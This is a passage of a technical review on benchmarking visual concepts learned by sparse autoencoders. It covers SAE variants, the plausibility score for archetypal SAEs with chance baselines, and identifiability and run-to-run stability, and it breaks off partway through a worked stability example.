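# Benchmarks for visual concepts learned by sparse autoencoders: plausibility, identifiability and agreement with human labels

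## How sparse autoencoders find visual features, and what a test of them must show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. The larger network, here a vision model, turns each image into long lists of numbers called activations. Each number is the output of one neuron, and a neuron rarely stands for one thing. The same neuron might respond to dogs' noses, fishing nets and printed text, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the activations represent more concepts than there are neurons. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions taken from a set of thousands, and researchers hope that each direction will be monosemantic, meaning that it stands for only one concept. The technique comes from work on language models. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective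 remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found one SAE unit that responded to hens and another that responded to the printed word MILK.

Showing that a whole dictionary of directions deserves to be called "concepts" is much harder than picking out a few such examples, and the difficulty begins with the SAE's input.

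### From an image to activations

Most of the models in this literature are vision transformers, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches $P$ pixels wide, giving $N = HW/P^2$ patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 196 patches in a 14 × 14 grid. A learned matrix turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" model), and the model adds a vector that encodes the patch's position. A stack of layers then updates all the vectors. Each layer includes a step called self-attention, which mixes information between patches, so after a few layers a patch's vector describes more than the pixels in that patch. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) therefore separates the patch features of CLIP that carry local information from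 those that carry the context of the whole image.

For classification, the model needs one vector per image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned vector, the class token (CLS), before the patch vectors. It corresponds to no part of the image, and its final state summarizes the whole image. If a model has no class token, researchers can average the patch vectors instead.

An SAE can train on the patch vectors or on the image-level vector, called the CLS token. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) does both with DINOv3, a model trained without labels. Each image of 256 × 256 pixels gives 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The patch SAE has 16,384 features and the CLS SAE has 4,096. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the patch SAE trained on 100 million vectors and the CLS SAE on only two million, since each image supplies just one CLS vector. *Steering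 CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) finds 300 to 700 active features at a typical patch, with more in the centre of the image, but few for the CLS token until around the sixth or seventh layer.

Location matters most for testing. A patch-level SAE assigns every feature a strength at every patch, and these strengths, laid out on the patch grid, form an activation map. Lim and colleagues use this map as a soft mask to pick out, for example, the yellow flowers in a photograph. An image-level SAE gives each feature a single strength for the whole image, so it may detect a hen but can't show where the hen is. *CFM* (2026) moves from pooled CLIP vectors to patch vectors for this reason.

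There is more than one simple way to turn a feature's activations on patches into a score for the whole image. Lim and colleagues count the patches where the feature exceeds a small threshold. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) takes the feature's maximum over the patches. A beak feature that activates strongly on only one patch ranks high under the maximum but low under the count. Any benchmark that compares patch-level features with labels for whole images depends on this choice.

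### The network and its variants

Let $x$ be one activation vector of $d$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a vector $z$ of $m$ feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and $d_j$ is the atom of feature $j$, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The atoms together make up the dictionary. It is much larger than the vector it describes: for CLIP's 768 numbers Lim and colleagues use 49,152 features. Training minimises

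$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. No label enters anywhere. The natural choice for $S$ is the number of non-zero entries of $z$, written $L_0$, but this number changes in jumps and offers ordinary gradient training nothing to follow. The main variants differ largely in how they get round that problem.

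- The ReLU SAE zeroes negative values and penalises the sum of the strengths, $L_1$, which has the side effect of shrinking features that ought to be strongly active.
- The TopK SAE of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $k$ largest values for each vector, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty.
- *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ vectors, so that a crowded patch can use more features than a patch of sky; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.
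- The JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each feature, passes larger values through unchanged, and penalises $L_0$ itself by means of an approximate gradient.
- The Matryoshka SAE, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, must rebuild the input from its first few features alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early features.

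### Why good reconstruction is not enough

The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect sparse autoencoders to find concepts. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) define it as the claim that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of atoms, $x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$, under three conditions. There are many more atoms than dimensions ($m \gg d$), any two unit-length atoms are nearly perpendicular ($|d_i \cdot d_j| \le \varepsilon$), and only a few weights are nonzero. Requiring atoms to be nearly perpendicular does not greatly limit their number. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can hold this way, with each still readable by a linear operation, may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

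An SAE could satisfy all three conditions with directions that mean nothing to anyone, because none of the conditions refers to human interpretation. Chiaburu and colleagues adopt a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which each direction also matches a concept that humans can interpret, and they point out that the three conditions are at most necessary for it.

In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for language-model SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) imagine an SAE of unlimited width that uses one active feature at a time. It could store a separate atom for every activation and so reconstruct perfectly, with the best possible sparsity, but it would only be a catalogue of its inputs. Finite SAEs have a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values. When the decoder could move only slightly from its random start, the SAE preserved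 a language model's behaviour about as well as a fully trained ReLU SAE, and sometimes better. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), Mencattini and colleagues treat the SAE as a compression scheme, where the number of active features measures the size of the message and the reconstruction error measures its distortion. They conclude that, for a fixed number of active features, the dictionary with the lowest error can have polysemantic atoms.

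### Splitting, absorption and composition

Training sparse autoencoders to keep few features active causes three known distortions. Bussmann and colleagues give the clearest account, mostly with examples from language.

Feature splitting divides one human concept among several features. For example, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single feature for punctuation marks, leaving no feature for the general concept. In absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing on cases covered by a specialised one. Bussmann and colleagues observed this in a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 features, one fired on "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily"; with 1,000 features, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own feature. Composition merges concepts that occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", into a single feature for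 red triangles.

Training rewards such results because they need fewer active features. Suppose that every bird patch contains a direction $b$, and that duck patches contain $b + k$, where $k$ is what distinguishes ducks from other birds. A dictionary with the atoms $b$ and $k$ needs two active features for a duck. If an atom pointing along $b + k$ replaces $k$, a duck needs only one. The reconstruction is still exact and the dictionary is the same size, but the "bird" feature is now a feature for birds other than ducks. Composition also reduces the number of active features, but it uses more atoms. Four colours and four shapes make eight separate features or sixteen combined ones, and a bigger dictionary has room for the sixteen. This fits the finding of *A is for Absorption* (2024) that wider and sparser SAEs show more absorption. It also means that adding features can make a dictionary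 less useful to people while improving its reconstruction.

It is less obvious what counts as a distortion in images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) give the example of "striped belly" being divided between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, which they call splitting. One could equally argue that "striped belly" is a composite label and that the SAE has separated it correctly. The answer depends on whether the annotator's labels or the model's features are taken as the basic units.

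### What "interpretable" can mean

If the images that activate a feature most strongly all show hens, calling the feature interpretable could mean any of several things, which require different evidence.

One claim is that the model uses the direction. A direction can be present in the activations even if no later layer depends on it. Lim and colleagues test this claim by ablation. They replace CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, switch off chosen features and measure the change in classification. Another test compares the SAE's atoms with the directions a classifier uses to separate its classes.

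A test must show whether a feature belongs to the model or only to one training run. If training with a new random seed yields a dictionary without a hen feature, the first dictionary was one of several possible descriptions, however convincing its pictures. Testing whether features recover known causes is a separate task, because it requires images whose contents the experimenter controls. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced two terms to this field: "plausibility", for agreement with classification directions, and "identifiability", for recovery from synthetic mixtures.

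A feature should also fire in the right place. A hen feature should fire on the hen, preferably on all of it, and not on the straw. The standard training loss does nothing to encourage this because it treats each patch as a separate example. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling an image's patches together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged.

Last, a person shown the images should be able to recognise what they have in common. This is what most people mean by the word, but a feature can seem to meet this requirement on too little evidence. The ten images that activate a feature most strongly don't show what causes its thousands of weaker responses, and the "hen" feature may also fire on wire netting. Recognition doesn't settle the other matters either. The model may rely heavily on a direction that corresponds to a texture nobody has a name for, and a feature that anyone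 would call "hen" may have no effect on the model's output.

### Counting hits and misses

Several of these tests come down to comparing where a feature fires with where a concept is. Suppose that an image has 196 patches, that a bird covers 20 of them, and that a feature fires on 16, of which 12 lie on the bird. Precision is the share of the firings that are right, 12/16 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the bird that the feature finds, 12/20 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean,

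$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67 .$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the 12 shared patches by the 24 where the bird is present, the feature fires, or both, which gives 0.50. For a single pair of regions, IoU and $F_1$ always rank candidates in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, although IoU is usually lower. Accuracy would be misleading here, since a feature that never fires is correct on 176 of the 196 patches, or 90%. The same counting works for whole images, by comparing whether the feature fires anywhere in each image with whether the label is present.

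Neither score means much without a baseline. If the bird filled half the image, a feature that fired on every patch would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving it the same F1 of 0.67 as the fairly good detector above. A large dictionary also has thousands of features, so one may match a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract an untrained baseline, the score that an SAE with random weights gets on the same test.

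A linear probe is also useful because it gives a rough ceiling on the F1 score. The probe is a linear classifier trained with labels on the raw activations. It computes $w \cdot x + c$ for each patch and predicts "bird" when the result is positive. Suppose it predicts "bird" for 20 patches and is right about 18, for an F1 of 0.90. The activations then contain the information in linear form, but the SAE's best feature, with an F1 of 0.67, failed to isolate it. If the probe also scored only 0.67, the vision model would be the more likely cause of the SAE's low score.

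Researchers can also train a probe on only the $k$ most relevant SAE features. Suppose a second feature fires on six of the eight bird patches that the first one missed, and on no other patches. If a patch counts as bird when either feature fires, F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.86. *A is for Absorption* treats such a jump from adding one more feature as a sign of splitting. If the second feature barely raises F1 while the probe on the raw activations stays at 0.90, the concept is either spread thinly over many features or missing from the dictionary.

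## Alignment with a classifier's own directions: the plausibility score

An image classifier's last layer holds one weight vector per class, which it uses to decide between the classes. These vectors are similar to linear probes, but they require no further labelled images or training. Fel and colleagues take them as directions that the model certainly uses, and their plausibility score measures how closely an SAE's atoms match them. Computing the score takes only the SAE's decoder and the classifier's last layer, without raters or images.

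Let $v_i$ be the weight vector of class $i$ and $x$ the activation that reaches the last layer. The model gives the class a score, called a logit, equal to $v_i \cdot x$ plus a constant, and the class with the highest logit wins. To find the plausibility of a dictionary with $m$ atoms, scale every class vector and every atom to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For each of the $c$ classes keep the cosine of the best-aligned atom, then take the average:

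$$\text{Plausibility} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\ \max_{1 \le j \le m}\ v_i \cdot d_j .$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) for hen, (0.6, 0.8, 0) for duck and (0, 0, 1) for fishing reel, and an SAE has four atoms.

| Class | $d_1$ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | $d_2$ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) | $d_3$ = (0, 1, 0) | $d_4$ = (−1, 0, 0) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
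| Duck | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.96 |
| Fishing reel | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.96 + 0.80)/3 ≈ 0.85. Atom $d_1$ is the best match for both birds, and this sharing doesn't lower the score. Atom $d_3$ is the best match for no class, which doesn't lower the score either. Atom $d_4$ points directly away from "hen" and adds nothing to the score, although a feature that lowers the hen logit could matter a good deal for the model's predictions.

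If the last layer is applied directly to the activation, feature $j$ adds $t\,(v_i \cdot d_j)$ to the logit of class $i$ when it is active with strength $t$. Among atoms of equal length, the one with the highest cosine with $v_i$ therefore raises that logit the most. But the formula leaves out the encoder, which determines when the feature fires. A dictionary whose decoder atoms include copies of the class vectors would score 1 even if the corresponding features never activated.

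Another weakness is that adding the same vector $u$ to every class vector may change the plausibility score a great deal without changing the model's probabilities, because every logit changes by the same amount, $u \cdot x$. If $u$ is long enough, all the class vectors point nearly the same way, and a single atom along $u$ matches every class. Subtracting the average class vector first would remove this ambiguity, but the published formula does not include this step.

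### Atoms built out of data

Fel and colleagues introduced the score together with a new kind of SAE. They had found that repeated training runs give different dictionaries, and they attributed this to the decoder being unconstrained. A standard SAE can learn atoms that resemble no activation the vision model has ever produced, which the Kempner Institute's post on the method, *Archetypal SAEs*, calls "floating" directions. The gradient of the reconstruction loss shows how they might arise. One part of it pulls the atoms towards the data, while the other depends on the atoms' current positions, and therefore on their random initialization.

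The archetypal SAE (A-SAE) removes that freedom. Each atom must be a convex combination of data points, meaning a weighted average whose weights are all non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such averages is the data's convex hull; for three points it is the triangle between them. In matrix form,

$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i W_{ji} = 1,$$

where each row of $D$ is an atom and each row of $C$ is a point from which the atoms may be mixed. Ideally $C$ would contain every activation in the training set, but a single pass over ImageNet yields more than 250 million patch vectors from DINOv2. Fel and colleagues therefore ran K-Means, which sorts vectors into groups and represents each group by its average, or centroid. They kept 32,000 centroids as $C$. Training then adjusts only the weights $W$ and the encoder: at each step the method sets negative weights to zero and rescales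 each row to sum to one.

Because 32,000 averages can't reach the outermost points of the data, Fel and colleagues also define a relaxed version, RA-SAE, in which every atom may deviate a little from its weighted average:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda \rVert_2^2 \le \delta .$$

Their pseudocode applies the limit slightly differently, shortening each atom's deviation to a length of at most $\delta$. In either version, how far an atom can turn depends on both $\delta$ and the length of the weighted average. If the average has length 10, a deviation of length 1 turns it by at most 6 degrees. If the centroids largely cancel and leave an average shorter than 1, a deviation of length 1 can point the atom in any direction. According to the Kempner Institute's documentation, *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, the software sets $\delta$ to 1 by default and also trains a positive multiplier,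 so atoms may lie outside the hull on a ray that passes through it. The multiplier changes an atom's length but not its direction, so by itself it doesn't affect a cosine.

The constraint barely reduces reconstruction quality. On DINOv2, with 2,000 atoms, RA-SAE explains 89.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.5% for a TopK SAE. RA-SAE's atoms are also much closer to real activations. The average cosine similarity between an atom and its closest data point is 0.94, compared with 0.45 for TopK.

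### Scores and chance levels

Fel and colleagues computed plausibility for three classifiers at seven dictionary sizes. ConvNeXt and ResNet are convolutional networks, which compute their activations by sliding small filters over the image, and ViT is a vision transformer. The chance rows in the table were calculated for this report, assuming 2,048 dimensions for the convolutional networks and 768 for ViT.

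| Dictionary size | 512 | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ConvNeXt** | | | | | | | |
| TopK | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.168 |
| A-SAE | 0.217 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.389 | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.160 | 0.211 | 0.268 | 0.328 | 0.367 | 0.385 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.117 | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.312 | 0.434 | 0.520 | 0.558 |
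| Chance | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| **ResNet** | | | | | | | |
| TopK | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.306 | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.301 | 0.313 |
| A-SAE | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.601 | 0.603 | 0.611 | 0.613 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.605 | 0.607 | 0.608 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.619 | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| Chance | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
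| **ViT** | | | | | | | |
| TopK | 0.132 | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.281 | 0.294 |
| A-SAE | 0.208 | 0.246 | 0.282 | 0.310 | 0.336 | 0.358 | 0.372 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.315 | 0.341 | 0.350 | 0.391 | 0.410 |
| RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.150 | 0.212 | 0.294 | 0.362 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| Chance | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

RA-SAE with δ = 0.01 stays within 0.02 of A-SAE throughout. At the largest size, the archetypal dictionaries score highest on all three models, and on ConvNeXt and ViT the loosest of them scores highest by a wide margin. Results are mixed at small sizes. On ConvNeXt, RA-SAE with δ = 0.1 or δ = 1 scores below TopK at both 512 and 1,000 atoms. On ViT, it never scores below TopK, but with δ = 1 it scores below the strict A-SAE until the dictionary reaches 2,000 atoms.

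Adding atoms to an existing dictionary can never lower its score, because the formula takes a maximum. This applies to random atoms too, so large dictionaries start with an advantage. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for $d = 768$. The best of $m$ random atoms is a rare event several standard deviations out, and its expected cosine is roughly

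$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} .$$

This simple formula gives slightly high values, 0.13 for 512 atoms and 0.16 for 32,000, while a more accurate calculation gives 0.11 and 0.15.

The chance score depends on $d$. Fel and colleagues give 2,048 dimensions for ConvNeXt, and the last layer of ResNet50 has the same width. They do not give the width of their ViT. If it was the "Large" model, with 1,024 dimensions instead of 768, the chance score would range from about 0.10 to 0.13.

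Some of the scores look poor compared with these chance levels. The smallest TopK dictionary on ViT scores 0.132, where random atoms would score 0.11. On ConvNeXt, TopK scores the same with 32,000 atoms as with 512, but chance rises over that range, so its margin over chance shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. RA-SAE with δ = 1 on ViT goes from slightly above chance to more than three times chance as the dictionary grows. Random directions therefore don't explain the gap at large sizes.

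Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because real activations don't spread evenly over all dimensions. If, for illustration, the atoms and the class vectors all lay in the same 200-dimensional subspace of ViT's space, the best of 32,000 random atoms from that subspace would score about 0.29, as high as the trained TopK SAE. The baseline therefore depends heavily on how the random directions are chosen. An untrained SAE would be a better baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained and untrained SAEs on CLIP by looking at the images that activate each feature. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the untrained ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous.

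Standardisation also complicates the comparison between atoms and class vectors. Before training the SAEs, Fel and colleagues standardised the activations element by element, which normally means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation $s_i$. The atoms are therefore in the standardised space, while the class vectors are in the original one. To compare them properly, one must multiply each coordinate of the class vector by $s_i$. For example, if the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the class vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), and its cosine with an atom along (1, 1) is 0.89. Without the correction, the cosine would be 1. Fel and colleagues do not state whether they made this correction. Omitting it could raise or lower the scores of the trained SAEs but would not change the chance level, because random atoms favour no direction.

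### What a score of 0.5 can mean

Fel and colleagues conclude from the table that RA-SAE produces "semantically meaningful dictionaries". But matching class vectors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dictionary's atoms to be meaningful.

A dictionary that people would probably admire can still have a plausibility score well below 1. If the hen vector is an equal mixture of four perpendicular atoms, for comb, beak, feathers and feet, the SAE has explained the class completely, in parts that anyone could name. But an equal mixture of $n$ perpendicular atoms has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each one, so the class scores only 0.5. TopK's score of 0.168 on ConvNeXt would result if every class vector were an equal mixture of about 35 perpendicular atoms. Nothing shows that this is the case, but the score can't rule it out.

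A bad dictionary could score as well as a trained one. ImageNet in its usual form has 1,000 classes. If their vectors were roughly perpendicular, one could sort the classes at random into 250 groups of four and make one atom from the average of each group. An atom for hens, fishing reels, teapots and lorries would have a cosine of 0.5 with each of its four classes. This dictionary of 250 polysemantic atoms would match the best RA-SAE on ViT, which has 32,000. The ResNet results suggest that classes do share atoms in practice. With 512 atoms for 1,000 classes, at least nearly half the classes must share their best atom with another class, yet A-SAE scores 0.592, almost as much as with 32,000 atoms. Some of this sharing may be sensible, such as one atom for several breeds of dog, but the score does not distinguish it from arbitrary grouping.

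An atom can match a class vector perfectly and still respond to things other than the class. Class vectors come from training a network to separate classes, so they can include anything that helps with that. If most photographs of some fish show an angler holding it, the vector for that fish may also encode hands, and an atom that copies the vector will respond to both. A match also doesn't show where in the image the atom fires. Attention mixes information between patches, so an atom aligned with "hen" may well be active on the straw around the bird.

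Most of the concepts one hopes to find in a dictionary have no class vector. Fel and colleagues show features from an RA-SAE on DINOv2 that include one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and separate ones for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws. The shadow and petal-edge features get no credit in the plausibility score, and a single blurry "rabbit" atom would score higher than the four separate parts.

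The plausibility table omits DINOv2, one of the five models in the paper, and SigLIP, which learns from images and captions. Neither model comes with a layer of class weights, nor does CLIP, on which many vision SAEs are trained. Researchers could train a linear probe on such a model and use the probe's weights instead, but they would have to choose the classes themselves, and the probe's directions would depend on how they trained it. The target would then no longer be a set of directions that the model certainly uses.

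### Whether data-based atoms have a head start

A-SAE builds its atoms from averages of the data, and class vectors may lie close to such averages. If they do, part of A-SAE's advantage on the plausibility score existed before training.

The reason to suspect this is neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) described. When a classifier keeps training after it labels nearly all its training images correctly, the last-layer activations of each class come to cluster tightly around their mean. The class's weight vector comes to point in the same direction as that mean after the mean activation over all images is subtracted. The match is close enough that *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses class weights as a stand-in for the arrangement of the class means.

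In a fully collapsed classifier, all images of hens would have nearly the same activation, and K-Means with enough centroids would place one at that activation. Standardising the data subtracts the overall mean, so the centroid would point along the hen vector, apart from the rescaling of coordinates. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, each archetypal atom starts as a single centroid, so an A-SAE with enough atoms could score close to 1 before training. This is an inference from the two constructions, and Fel and colleagues did not test it.

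Real classifiers fall short of that extreme. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for neural collapse that include noise-free labels and training past the point of zero error, and training on large image collections rarely meets both. Neural collapse also concerns the vector that the last layer reads, which may not resemble the patch vectors that an SAE trains on. In ResNet the two are closely related, because the network averages the vectors from all positions and applies the class weights to the average. In the original ViT, the last layer reads only the class token.

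The published scores best fit the suspicion that the centroids account for most of the plausibility score on ResNet, where the archetypal dictionaries reach about 0.6 with 512 atoms and hardly improve at larger sizes or other values of $\delta$. The ConvNeXt and ViT results suggest otherwise. With 32,000 atoms, loosening the constraint from δ = 0 to δ = 1 raises the score from 0.400 to 0.558 on ConvNeXt and from 0.372 to 0.501 on ViT. If closeness to the data were the whole explanation, letting atoms move away from it should not help so much. Scoring the 32,000 K-Means centroids without any SAE training would separate the two effects. The plausibility table has no such row, so we can't tell from it how much of RA-SAE's lead comes from learning and how much from the points it starts with.

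## Why two training runs can give different concepts: identifiability and stability

An SAE with a high plausibility score can still learn a different dictionary each time it is trained, which is the problem that led Fel and colleagues to build the archetypal SAE. The data may not determine a unique dictionary, or they may determine one that training fails to find. The first case is a lack of identifiability, which depends on the data and the constraints rather than on any particular run.

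### What the data can determine

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the method's constraints allow only one, apart from two harmless changes. Renumbering the features leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and so does doubling the length of an atom while halving the feature's strength, because $z_j d_j = (z_j/2)(2d_j)$. Such a dictionary is usually called "unique up to permutation and scale".

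Suppose that a vision model records two properties of each patch, how red it is and how round, as the two coordinates of its activation, and that the data hold three patches. Two dictionaries rebuild all three exactly:

| Patch | Strengths on atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Strengths on atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | ⅓ and ⅓ |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

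A TopK SAE that allows two active features has zero loss with either dictionary. If the loss instead penalizes the number of active features, the second dictionary scores better because it uses four activations and the first uses six, even though its atoms mean "mostly red, somewhat round" and "mostly round, somewhat red". One more patch at (3, 0), red but not round, would rule out the second dictionary, because rebuilding that patch would take strengths of 2 and −1, and SAE strengths can't be negative. Recovering the true concepts therefore depends on data in which one occurs without the other.

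The best-known negative result comes from research on disentanglement, which seeks representations where each number tracks one cause of variation, such as an object's colour or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without labels unless one makes assumptions about both the method and the data. For example, suppose two independent causes follow the same bell curve. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and have the same bell curves, but each mixes both of the old ones. Someone who sees only the resulting images can't tell which pair produced them. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent causes with a probability density, and its proof constructs infinitely many such mixtures. *A Commentary on the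 Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinite data, but that it ignores structure that real data may have.

SAEs assume this kind of structure, namely linearity and sparsity. A cause that is exactly zero most of the time has no ordinary probability density, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. But SAEs still need assumptions, and these must match how the vision model stores its concepts. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, and found that random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They could not pick out the good models without labels.

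### A unique code and a unique dictionary

There are two kinds of uniqueness results that assume sparsity. Some show that each activation has only one sparse code for a given dictionary, while others show that the data determine the dictionary itself.

For a given dictionary of unit-length atoms, the relevant quantity is the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. By a theorem of Elad's, which *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data* restates, a code with $k$ active features is the sparsest possible if

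$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

It is also the only code of that size. If two different codes, each with $k$ active features, gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that sums to zero. The other $2k-1$ atoms can cancel at most a fraction $(2k-1)\mu$ of the atom with the largest weight, so they cannot cancel it completely when $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition above.

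Fel and colleagues define coherence the same way in their appendix, so their values can go straight into the formula. For dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, they report a coherence of 0.728 for TopK and 0.973 for RA-SAE, which gives bounds of 1.19 and 1.01. Both bounds guarantee uniqueness only when a single feature is active, and any dictionary without two parallel atoms has that guarantee. Guaranteeing uniqueness with two active features would require a coherence below 1/3. Fel and colleagues describe the codes as 90% sparse. If that means 90% of the features are off, about 200 are active, and the guarantee would require a coherence below 0.0025.

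No dictionary of this size can meet that requirement. The Welch bound, given in *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing*, sets a floor on the coherence of $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}} .$$

For 2,000 atoms in DINOv2's 768 dimensions, the lowest possible mutual coherence is about 0.028. If a dictionary reached it, any exact code with up to 18 active features would be guaranteed to be the unique sparsest one.

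Codes can be unique even when the condition fails. Coherence depends only on the most similar of about two million pairs of atoms, so one pair of near-duplicates can make it fail. If any 768 atoms are linearly independent, exact codes with up to 384 active features are still unique. But this uniqueness is fragile. Replacing an atom with another at a cosine of 0.973 loses only about 5% of its squared contribution, an error easily hidden in the 10% of variance that these SAEs leave unexplained. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the encoder, a single, nearly linear layer, is also too simple to compute the codes to which the theory applies.

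Uniqueness of the dictionary asks more of the data. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that some true dictionary generated the data, with at most $k$ active atoms per example and no two such codes giving the same activation. They prove that with enough suitably varied examples, any other dictionary that rebuilds the data exactly with $k$ active atoms is the true one, up to permutation and scale. One version of the theorem needs $k+1$ random examples of every possible set of $k$ atoms, or

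$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k} .$$

With 2,000 atoms, that is 6 million examples for $k=2$ and 5.3 billion for $k=3$. The second figure is about twenty times the number of patch vectors in one pass over ImageNet. Fewer examples may be enough, since the theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary. But photographs will never include every combination of concepts, and the proof requires exact reconstruction. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a uniqueness result for TopK SAEs that also requires zero error. Theory therefore neither guarantees nor rules out a unique dictionary for the SAEs that people train on vision models.

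### Measuring the agreement between runs

Without a guarantee, researchers can train twice and compare. Fel and colleagues scale every atom to length 1, pair each atom of one dictionary with a different atom of the other, and choose the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average cosine:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j \cdot d'_{\pi(j)} .$$

Their definition also allows sign changes, so opposite atoms can count as a match, even though a feature with non-negative strengths can't replace its opposite.

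Suppose that two runs with three atoms each have these cosines:

| | $d'_1$ | $d'_2$ | $d'_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| $d_2$ | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $d_3$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

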